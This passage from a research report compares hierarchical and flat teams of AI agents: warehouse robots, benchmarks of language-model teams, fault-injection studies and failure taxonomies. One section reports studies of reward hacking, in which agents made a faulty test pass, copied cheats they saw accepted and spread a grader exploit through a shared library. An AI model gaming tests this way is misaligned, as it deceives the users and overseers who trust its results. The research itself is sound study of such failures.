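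A manager helped most when the workers were too alike. In the large robot warehouse, flat learners that shared one policy per worker type often collided or blocked each other, and completed 72 order lines per hour. Adding a manager that spread them across zones raised this to 85.

One of the industry rules also uses standing roles, giving each picker a fixed zone. It was slower than a rule that has pickers and vehicles travel in groups in the three undivided warehouses with human pickers, but 19 percent faster in the warehouse with two halves joined by a passage. One would expect this from Simon's argument about nearly decomposable systems, since fixed zones avoid long trips between halves.

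The hierarchy's lead over flat learners may depend partly on the length of training. All the learners had 10,000 simulated runs, and the hierarchies improved faster, so the flat learners might have caught up with more training. The manager also saw every current order, while a flat vehicle working with human pickers saw only its own. Testing a flat team whose vehicles could see all the orders would separate the effect of the manager's assignments from the effect of its extra information.

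## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

The trained warehouse workers needed thousands of simulated runs to learn their jobs. But a language-model agent can start from a written instruction, so a researcher can turn a flat team into a hierarchy by changing a few prompts. Since late 2025, several groups have compared the two designs this way, using the same models and tasks for both.

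Unlike an order to a truck, which only tells it where to go, a manager's instruction to a language model both assigns a task and alters what the worker writes, as Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand point out in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026). For example, if a manager calls a draft weak, the writer may tone down claims that were correct.

The content of an instruction also matters more than the job title given to the agent. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote programs that make predictions from five datasets. Calling the model a data scientist, a researcher or an engineer made almost no difference. Expert instructions on how to do the work raised the score on one dataset from about 42 out of 100 to between 96 and 100. Scores that high are unusual for such tasks, and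 some programs may have had access to the answers by mistake. The finding about job titles doesn't depend on those scores, and it suggests that a title alone does not give an agent a role.

Communication between agents also uses tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Users usually pay for each token, and a model can take in only so many at once. A single agent has the whole history of its work available, while team members have to condense their information into messages and use tokens to read each other's.

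### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one of six benchmarks and one of five designs. The first version covered 180, so older summaries give different figures. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The five designs were one agent alone, three independent agents, a flat team of three that debate, an orchestrator with three workers, and a hybrid in which the orchestrator's workers also message each other.

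Results ranged from an 80.8 percent improvement on one agent, for the orchestrated team on financial analysis, to a 70.0 percent decline, for independent agents on a planning task in the game Minecraft. The table gives one agent's average success rate and each team's change relative to it:

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Debating team | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
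| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |

The extreme results reflect how well the work splits into parts. A question about a merger might need regulatory news, company filings and an assessment of operations, which three workers can research at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. An orchestrated team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

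Much of the gain on financial analysis came from using multiple agents, even without an orchestrator or debate. Independent agents, which never saw each other's work, raised the success rate from 35 percent to about 55 percent. Adding an orchestrator raised it to 63 percent.

The teams probably also used more computing than the single agent. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but their settings allowed one agent 10 steps and an orchestrated team's workers a total of up to 45. The orchestrated team also succeeded about as often as one agent but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Extra computing may therefore explain part of the teams' gains, and it makes their losses on Minecraft planning more striking.

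Teams helped less when one agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop being worthwhile once one agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. On software repair, GPT-5 nano's success rate rose from 5 percent alone to 35 percent in an orchestrated team, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70 to 50 percent. This pattern is the study's most robust statistical finding, since it holds after corrections for testing many hypotheses and for having only six benchmarks. But chance may exaggerate it, because each model attempted only 20 software tasks, and if the single agent has an unusually bad run, every team looks better by comparison.

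### An orchestrator or a debate

The hierarchical (orchestrated) and flat (debating) teams performed similarly. The debating team did better on four of the six benchmarks, but none of the gaps exceeded about 5 percentage points. Averaged over all six, the debating team succeeded in 46 percent of tasks and the orchestrated team in 44 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that debate suits web browsing because agents can explore many routes in parallel.

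A smaller test on web browsing used models of different strength for the orchestrator and the workers. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. The differences were only 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance, but they give no reason to reserve the best model for the orchestrator.

Peng and colleagues, whose mixtures of the two designs appeared earlier, found much larger gaps between the pure designs. Both teams used the model Qwen3-Next-80B. The table gives their average accuracy:

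| Test | Orchestrated team | Flat team | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 22% | 95% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| Exam questions, after practice on similar ones | 71% | 64% | 85% |
| Graduate-level problems (RBench-T) | 56% | 55% | 73% |
| SMFR | 24% | 4% | 41% |

Some of these gaps probably have little to do with who was in charge. Accuracy on the reasoning puzzles rose from 22 to 75 percent when a coordinator split them up, sent almost every piece to the orchestrated team, and combined the results into the final answer. The same orchestrator and workers did nearly all the work with and without the coordinator, so the team alone may have solved many puzzles but presented the answers badly.

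Practice also affected the comparison. The flat team could look up its past work on 634 similar puzzles, while the orchestrator saw only summaries of how well each worker had done. On the exam questions, the flat team scored higher when both teams had practised on puzzles, but the orchestrated team scored higher when both had practised on exam questions. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the flat team's two runs after exam practice differed by 36 points.

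Results varied more between runs when the coordinator handed out broad subtasks than when it handed out narrow ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a broad subtask leaves the receiving team more choices, so small differences in what the model writes can lead to different outcomes.

The shape of the communication network also affects how well agents coordinate. Orogat and colleagues gave groups of up to 100 agents coordination puzzles and varied who could write to whom. Only groups in which everyone could write to everyone else reliably reached a common decision. But when 50 agents had to pair off, the fully connected group scored 0.24 and a group with a hierarchical network scored 0.80. However, the hierarchical group had 13 rounds of messages and the fully connected group only 3, because the researchers allowed more rounds when messages had further to travel. Like Leavitt's experiments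 with students, these tests concern communication rather than authority.

### What error amplification measures

In its usual sense, error amplification is how much more often a team fails than one agent. Kim and colleagues define this as

A = E(team) / E(one agent),

where E is the share of tasks that end in failure. They report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. On the first four benchmarks in their table above, independent agents failed 63.0 percent of the time and one agent 53.4 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.18. The orchestrated team failed 53.7 percent of the time, for a ratio of 1.01.

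The study also reports "trace-level" factors, which estimate, from the tokens in each run's logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for orchestrated teams, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for the debating team and 17.2 for independent agents. These cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed more than half the time and no team could fail twice as often.

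The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Kim and colleagues give no formula for it. It is highest for independent agents, even though they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in a separate count of error types. The factor by itself also had no clear relation to success once the researchers controlled for their other measures.

The count of error types is better evidence that checking helps. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1 percent of cases, which is within the range for a single agent. Debating teams did so in 11.2 percent of cases and orchestrated teams in 8.3 percent. Debate therefore provided most of the benefit of an orchestrator, as one would expect if the benefit comes from checking, as in the earlier calculation of failure rates. Experiments with deliberately faulty agents test more directly how errors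 spread.

### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 coefficients that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success on the task, and measures of coordination such as overhead. They fitted the equation to four fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted every configuration.

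In cross-validation, the equation explained about 37 percent of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A version that used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

The equation was much better at ranking the designs. It picked the best of the five for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule based only on the model's ability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. In a test of three newer models on web browsing, the equation predicted that the hybrid would do best with each model, but the debating team, the orchestrated team or both did better every time. A designer with a new model or an unfamiliar task should therefore run a small trial of each design before relying on the equation.

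### A manager that can send work back

Comparing whole teams cannot show which parts of an orchestrator's job help and which do harm. In September 2026, Agachan and colleagues reported an experiment on one of those parts, the authority to reject work and require a revision.

In one experiment, teams of language-model agents wrote business reports about laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. For each of 43 laptops, a hierarchical team and a flat team wrote one report each, with the same models in the same roles. The hierarchical team's manager could return work for revision up to twice. The flat team's manager passed work along and could comment on it, but nobody had to revise anything. Five language models scored all 86 reports on a scale of 1 to 5.

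The flat teams' reports scored higher on usefulness (d = 0.42) and clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The absolute gaps were small, with average usefulness at 4.72 for the flat teams and 4.62 for the hierarchical ones. Both kinds of team got the laptops' specifications almost entirely right.

Drafts saved during the runs suggest that the difference arose during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, variety of vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". Second drafts typically kept 88 percent of the earlier text and added about two hedging words per 1,000. The finished hierarchical reports hedged 53 percent more often than the flat ones. Because the judges scored only finished reports, the drafts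 are not direct evidence that quality fell during revision.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority does harm when the manager cannot verify the work. But the flat team never revised its reports, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of authority from that of revision. A flat team whose writer chose to revise after reading the critic's comments might have hedged just as much. The managers also had different information, since the hierarchical one read everything the team had written and the flat one read only the latest piece. Both teams had the same fixed roles, so the experiment tests a supervisor's veto and provides little evidence about a planner that assigns roles.

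Other comparisons within the experiment also suggest that revision reduced clarity, but the evidence is weaker. In 11 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the manager sent nothing back, and those reports scored slightly higher than their flat counterparts, though the difference could be due to chance. Clarity was about 0.14 points lower for each time a manager sent work back, but this may be because managers returned the weakest drafts most often. The effect is also half as large without the three runs in which managers asked for a third revision.

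Using language models as judges is another weakness. The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, and they were the same five models that wrote the reports, so they may share preferences that human readers do not. All five still favoured the flat reports on usefulness, and four did on clarity. Two people who compared 20 pairs without knowing which report was which chose the flat one about half the time (21 of 39 decisions), and they often disagreed with each other.

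The judges may also have been wrong to penalise hedging. Writing that a laptop "may overheat" is an improvement if only two customers complained about heat. The researchers checked the specifications but not whether the reports' analysis was true, so they cannot say whether the more cautious reports were more accurate.

### Leaders, votes and final answers

Two other studies, both using tasks with fixed right answers, reached opposite conclusions about hierarchical and flat teams. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) used four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to answer questions that need common sense or social judgement and to classify posts as hateful or not.

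In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered separately, revised their answers after reading each other's, and took a majority vote. In the hierarchies, a leader told the other agents how to approach the question, for example by looking for counterexamples. The leader then read their answers and made the final decision, even if most of the team disagreed.

The flat teams were ahead by 5.26 percentage points on average. The researchers' table of accuracies implies a lead of about 8 points, so the exact size is uncertain, but the flat teams did better in 15 of the table's 16 pairings of model and task.

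Voting may explain much of this. As with the committee of judges described earlier, a majority can make fewer mistakes than one member, though agents built on the same model gain less because they share many mistakes. A leader that reads the same answers but trusts its own judgement can lose this benefit entirely. A hierarchy could also let its workers vote, and a flat team could decide without voting, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having a leader from the effect of voting.

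Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found the reverse on most tests. Their hierarchy resembles a company. Three executives decide how much effort a question needs and which skills to use, a drafter and a reviewer work on the answer with a specialist's help if necessary, and a final layer puts the answer into the required form. In the flat version, the agents discuss the question as equals. The table gives the flat team's score first and the hierarchy's second:

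| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that link several facts (MuSiQue) | 50 / 69 | 48 / 58 | 15 / 33 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 62 / 65 | 69 / 60 | 37 / 34 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 29 / 63 | 31 / 63 | 28 / 45 |

The hierarchy led in seven of the nine cases, but the large gaps on reading comprehension may not reflect better reasoning. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a correct answer in a long sentence can score badly. Some questions have no answer, and a system has to recognise this to get credit. GPT-5 mini alone scored only 31 on this test, which suggests that many of its answers were too long or that it answered questions it should have declined. A final layer that enforces short answers could fix much of this problem. The MuSR scores, which count correct answers,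 show no consistent advantage for the hierarchy.

### Costs in tokens

The studies also differ on which design uses fewer tokens. Agachan and colleagues' hierarchy used 51.5 percent more tokens per report than their flat team and took 34 percent longer. OrgAgent's hierarchy used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than its flat team. Kim and colleagues found little difference between orchestrated teams, which had 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, and debating teams, which had 23.9. A single agent had 67.7 and the hybrid team had 13.6.

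The number of messages each agent reads accounts for much of this. If seven equal agents each write a 300-token message and read all the others, together they read 7 × 6 × 300 = 12,600 tokens. If one of the seven is a planner that sends each of six workers a 300-token instruction and reads a 300-token report from each, the total is 3,600. OrgAgent's flat team shared one discussion, so its token use was closer to the first case. Its hierarchy could also skip the reviewer and the specialist when a question was easy. In the laptop experiment, both teams worked through the same sequence of roles, so the hierarchy's revisions were extra work.

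Either design can still use far more tokens than a single agent. OrgAgent's hierarchy used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same questions. On MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, its flat team used even more tokens than the hierarchy and often scored about the same as the single agent.

The framework, or toolkit, used to build an agent system can also affect its speed. Orogat and colleagues sent the question "What is 2+2?" through several frameworks. A direct request to the model took about half a second, and most frameworks took around a second or less. Concordia, a framework for social simulations, took more than 30 seconds. A minimal program with the same basic design took about half a second, so nearly all of Concordia's delay came from its implementation. A hierarchy built on one framework may therefore be slow because of the framework rather than because it is a hierarchy.

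### Three explanations for the disagreement

Agachan and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy helps when answers can be checked and hurts when they cannot. Their results and OrgAgent's fit this, but those of Muralidharan and colleagues do not, because flat teams did better in their experiments even though the questions had fixed answers.

Whether a hierarchy helps may depend on whether the manager can check answers during the work, rather than on whether an answer key exists. The experimenter uses the key to score the team, but the manager never sees it. OrgAgent's reviewer can compare an answer with the passage it was given, while the leader of a team answering a common-sense question has little to rely on except its own opinion. This doesn't explain the results on long stories, where agents also had the text but the flat team won with two of three models. Nobody has tested the explanation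 directly by giving the same manager a reliable checking tool for some reports and only its own judgement for others.

How easily a task splits into parts is a good guide to whether a team will beat one agent, but not to which kind of team will do better. In Kim and colleagues' study, the orchestrated team did slightly better on financial analysis, which splits easily, and the debating team did better on Minecraft planning, which does not. Peng and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Their flat team did best on puzzles and exam questions, which the researchers treated as sets of independent parts, while the orchestrated team led on the mathematics and SMFR tests, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

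Differences in model strength alone cannot explain the conflicting results either. Muralidharan and colleagues found flat teams ahead on all four tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but OrgAgent's hierarchy beat its flat team on two of three tests with a Llama model of the same size. The conflict more likely comes from differences in the tasks and in how each team produced its final answer.

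Model strength affects how well a team works under a planner's procedures. Orogat and colleagues tested a planning step in which the model had to write its plan in a strict format. On school mathematics problems, a weak model, Qwen-7B, broke the format 85 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 13 to 3 percent. When it could write the plan freely, its accuracy rose to 29 percent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, but planning did not make them more accurate on these problems. The strict format also made Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long. DESBench's factory results also depended heavily on the model.

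Newer models have since replaced most of those used in these experiments. Kim and colleagues' main results come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models, and OrgAgent's come from GPT-5 mini and two open models. The laptop experiment used more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these also have successors, as do GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. If the 45 percent threshold holds, teams will have less of an advantage over a single agent on the same tasks as models get stronger, though they could regain it on harder tasks. On software repair, Gemini 3 Flash working alone solved 80 percent of the problems, and none of the four kinds of team did better.

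## Experiments with faulty agents and studies of failed runs

When a team of language-model agents fails, its score does not show what caused the failure. A worker may have made a mistake, the planner may have divided the work badly, a message may have lost part of its content, or the scoring test may reward the wrong thing. To distinguish these causes, researchers insert one fault at a time and trace its effects through the team, or they read the records of runs that failed without an inserted fault.

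Suppose that five agents are writing a report on a company, and that in the hierarchical version one of them is the planner. If nobody checks the work, the faults would spread roughly as follows:

| Fault | Hierarchical team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| A worker misreads a sales figure | The planner uses the figure, but other workers see it only if the planner passes it on | Every agent that reads the message may reuse the figure |
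| The planner asks for the wrong year | All the workers research the wrong year | No agent can order this, though an early suggestion may mislead the rest |
| A message loses half its content | The planner works without the missing half | Other agents may have a complete copy |
| The client's checklist rewards padding | The planner may order padding from everyone | Agents may copy whichever padding passed |

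### Faulty workers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. To make the agent faulty, they either had a language model rewrite its instructions so that it did its usual job but made errors that were hard to notice, or used a program to alter its messages, normally putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers, all scored out of 100. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

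| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The programmer | 23.7 |
| "Flat" | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
| "Hierarchical" | MAD, AgentVerse | One debater or the solver | 5.5 |

Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation. The size of the hierarchies' advantage is uncertain because the paper's conclusion reports larger drops for them, of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods.

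The labels also differ from the definitions in this report. In MAD, two agents debate and a judge decides, but the judge assigns no roles. Camel counts as flat although one of its two agents instructs the other. In SPP, a single model plays several people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about authority.

The hierarchies' resilience is better evidence for the value of having a second answer than for hierarchy itself. When one debater in MAD is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's answer, while a linear team with a faulty programmer has no other code to use. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience partly to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer, and a flat team that voted on several answers might do as well. The mix of tasks may also exaggerate the hierarchies' advantage, since Self-collaboration and SPP attempted only programming,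 the most fragile task, while both hierarchies attempted all four.

Some inserted errors improved the result. In one Camel run, the other agent asked the programmer to correct an obvious inserted bug, and the programmer also fixed an older one. Agents were much worse at catching errors that came with reassurance. All six systems could accept faulty code if a comment claimed the bug was already fixed.

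A strong orchestrator does not necessarily filter out a weak worker's mistakes. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that, in two commercial coding tools, teams with a stronger orchestrator accepted false information nearly as often as their weaker worker did alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different failure in discussion among equals, a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

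### Faulty planners

In their main tests, Huang and colleagues never made MAD's judge or AgentVerse's recruiting step faulty. The two hierarchies depend most on these parts, so the results overstate how well they tolerate faults.

A smaller test did place the fault in a higher-level agent, but only in Camel and MetaGPT. Camel's programming score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent giving the instructions was faulty. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Both gaps suggest that faults in higher-level agents do more harm, but they amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164, so they could be due to chance.

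In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in how far an error spreads. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and counted the agents that relied on it. In two teams where a supervisor exchanged messages with every worker, a notice planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7 percent of agents in one team and 15.9 percent in the other. In teams where agents broadcast their messages to each other, the error reached nearly everyone within about three messages. Making some agents reviewers did not reliably stop it.

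A supervisor thus contained many worker errors that open discussion might have spread. For a team of one supervisor and four workers, the first team's figures imply that an error would reach an average of (100 + 4 × 9.7)/5, or about 28 percent of agents, if every agent were equally likely to start it. If the supervisor started two thirds of the errors, the average would be 70 percent.

Xie and colleagues model this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sⱼ be the probability that agent j accepts the error, and β the probability that an agent passes it along one link in one round. An agent that reads messages from several others then picks up the error with probability

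1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ).

Each agent that has accepted the error drops it with probability δ per round. A small error initially grows if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. For five agents, ρ is 2 when four workers exchange messages only with one supervisor, and 4 when all five exchange messages with each other. With the same β and δ, an error therefore takes hold more easily in the fully connected team.

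In the fitted model, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. The fitted β was at least 0.37, enough for an error to grow in either network. The arrangement mainly affected how quickly the error spread and how much its starting point mattered.

These experiments measured whether agents adopted an error, but not how much it harmed their work. Xie and colleagues also planted the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which the agent may trust more than a claim it encounters while working. Links between agents can carry corrections as well as errors, which may explain why *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams with more links were generally more resilient. Its hierarchical layout was also more resilient than a purely centralised one when the agents' instructions were identical.

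Planners also make more ordinary mistakes, such as format errors. AgentVerse first has a model list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. In *MASLab* (2025), format errors, notably at this step, accounted for 22 to 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures on three tests with a small model. These errors are easy to see, but *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer.

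None of these studies puts the same fault into a planner that assigns standing roles and into an otherwise identical flat team, then compares the quality of the two teams' work.

### Lost and incomplete messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages between agents that were otherwise working normally. They used 100 tasks, including shopping websites and software repair, with three models and three arrangements:

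- In the sequential team, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went through a verifier to an agent that made the final decision.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructed the worker and received the evidence directly.
- The "flat" team was the sequential team with one extra link, which sent a second copy of the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision.

Across nearly 16,000 faults, the team with the extra link succeeded 53.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential team and 3.2 percent for the hierarchy. The extra-link team's advantage came from the second copy. The result is not strong evidence for flat control, because this "flat" team still had a planner and a final decision-maker.

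The choice of faults also favoured the design with the extra link. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the final handover of evidence, where the second copy could help. When evidence went missing there, the extra link raised success by about 67 percentage points. When the fault affected an earlier request or a result from a website, the link changed success by less than one percentage point. Some tasks also counted as failures if the required evidence had not arrived, even when the final answer was right.

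A designer could keep the hierarchy and give the planner a second route for important evidence. A run can also recover from a lost result if its agents get more data later. On website administration tasks, agents consulted the site repeatedly. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost one result, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that received no other table all failed.

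Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with full records, 76 percent of those caused by partial content gave no immediate warning, but every failure caused by a completely lost final handover gave one.

The earlier simulation by Ullah and colleagues is a better test of authority under poor communication. It compared bidding defenders with a central commander, and the bidders did better.

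### Cheating that spreads between peers

A team can also pass its tests and still fail its users. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this problem with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to give the tests special treatment, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

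Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record that showed their teammates' code and whether it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Approval made copying more likely. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent. Seeing a working method also contributed to cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw it cheated.

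Teams could start cheating without a planted cheater. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

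Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, this time without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, overall cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Cheating also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat.

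Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind run, according to Import AI (2026). A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the group had used it to pass the remaining 34. This was a single run, with no other design for comparison.

Vaid's experiments imply that open sharing in flat teams can spread a shortcut as efficiently as it spreads good work. Workers under a planner could pick up the same habit if they read each other's submissions. The experiments had no planner with authority over the other agents, although one label named a fictional project lead who had accepted the cheat. They therefore don't show whether a planner could stop a cheat from spreading by hiding rejected work, or whether it would spread the cheat faster by approving it.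 A planner that relied on the same faulty test might even order its workers to cheat.

### What goes wrong in ordinary runs

Experiments with planted faults can measure what a fault does, but not how often it occurs naturally. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines naturally occurring failures in seven systems. Expert annotators read about 150 records of runs and developed categories from the problems they found. They refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed (a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then helped label more than 1,600 records.

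The result was a list of 14 failure types in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures they labelled:

| Group | Share | Failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task (11.8), losing the conversation history (2.8), disobeying a role (1.5) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent (1.9), withholding information (0.8) |
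| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1), checking too little or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

Agents rarely disobeyed their roles, so stricter obedience would have prevented few of these failures directly. Several of the most common types of failure, such as repeating steps, can also affect an agent working alone. The study did not compare hierarchical with flat control, and a type's share of all failures does not show how much damage it did. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later analyzed three newer models and found that failures in checking strongly predicted a failed task.

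Newer counts attribute more failures to the moderator or hierarchy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found this kind of failure in 42.9 percent. Because a run could have several labels, this figure is not comparable with the shares in the table. The study concluded that teams failed less because of isolated first mistakes than because they did not check or repair those mistakes or reach a sound agreement.

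In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label failures in four hierarchical systems. The labelers attributed 67.7 percent to the orchestrator and 32.3 percent to the workers. The orchestrator often lost track of the work, then repeated steps or stopped too early. But the labels assigned planning errors to the orchestrator and tool errors to the workers. The orchestrator also had to cope with the workers' mistakes, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge makes it look worse. The study had no flat team for comparison, so it cannot show whether removing the orchestrator would prevent these failures or shift them to other agents.

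Such labels are also uncertain when language models assign them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models could assign different causes to the same failed run, even when given the same inputs and definitions.

### Remedies and their effects

Researchers have measured several remedies, mostly against faulty workers, messages or peers:

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
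| Agents may challenge messages | Programming score, faulty programmer | 43 | 71 | Huang and colleagues |
| A separate inspector corrects messages | Same | 43 | 74 | Huang and colleagues |
| Both | Same | 43 | 75 | Huang and colleagues |
| Resend lost messages and ignore duplicates | Success with lost or duplicated messages | 0% | 100% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Check evidence and fetch it again if needed | Success with partial content | 56% | 100% | Zhou and colleagues |
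| One warning from an honest peer | Agents that cheat after seeing one cheater | 76% | 15% | Vaid |
| Two warnings | Same | 76% | 3% | Vaid |

The linear programming team in the first three rows scored 76 without a faulty agent, so the two remedies together recovered almost all of the loss. Cemri and colleagues also raised the success rate of ChatDev, the simulated software firm, without changing its model. Clearer role instructions added 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign that checked the program against the overall goal added 15.6.

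A check works best before the error reaches other agents. After Vaid's warnings, 82 percent of agents still cheated when the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, compared with 20 percent when it had no label. Xie and colleagues placed a filter between agents that split each message into claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and sent contradictions back for correction. Depending on its settings, it could also look up uncertain claims. The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

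The checker also needs access to uncorrupted evidence. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route to the evidence, their combined protections rescued none of 18 runs. Checking can also have side effects. In the laptop reports that Agachan and colleagues studied, revisions ordered by a manager came with more hedging.

Letting agents refuse orders is the natural remedy for a bad planner, but the evidence for it is indirect. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge messages from a faulty peer, which is easier than rejecting a superior's instruction. Refusal also carries a risk, since agents that could refuse work often halted production in the DESBench factory.

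Fallback rules cover agents that stop responding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing whether an orchestrator retries after a delay, escalates the problem if the retry fails, and reassigns a crashed worker's task. These rules depend on a working orchestrator. A backup planner would help if the first one crashed, as in the earlier reliability calculation, but none of these experiments included one. If the backup used the same model and read the same false notice, it could well repeat the first planner's mistake.

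## Reports from deployed teams of AI agents

Most of the experiments so far used short tasks and small teams. Software companies have run hundreds of language-model agents on one project for days or weeks, and some of their engineers have described how they organised the work. Their accounts cover hierarchical teams, flat teams and single agents, but none compares a hierarchy with a flat team on the same task under equal conditions. Many describe demonstrations, which differ from everyday use. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026) cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 percent of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

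### Cursor's move from equal agents to planners

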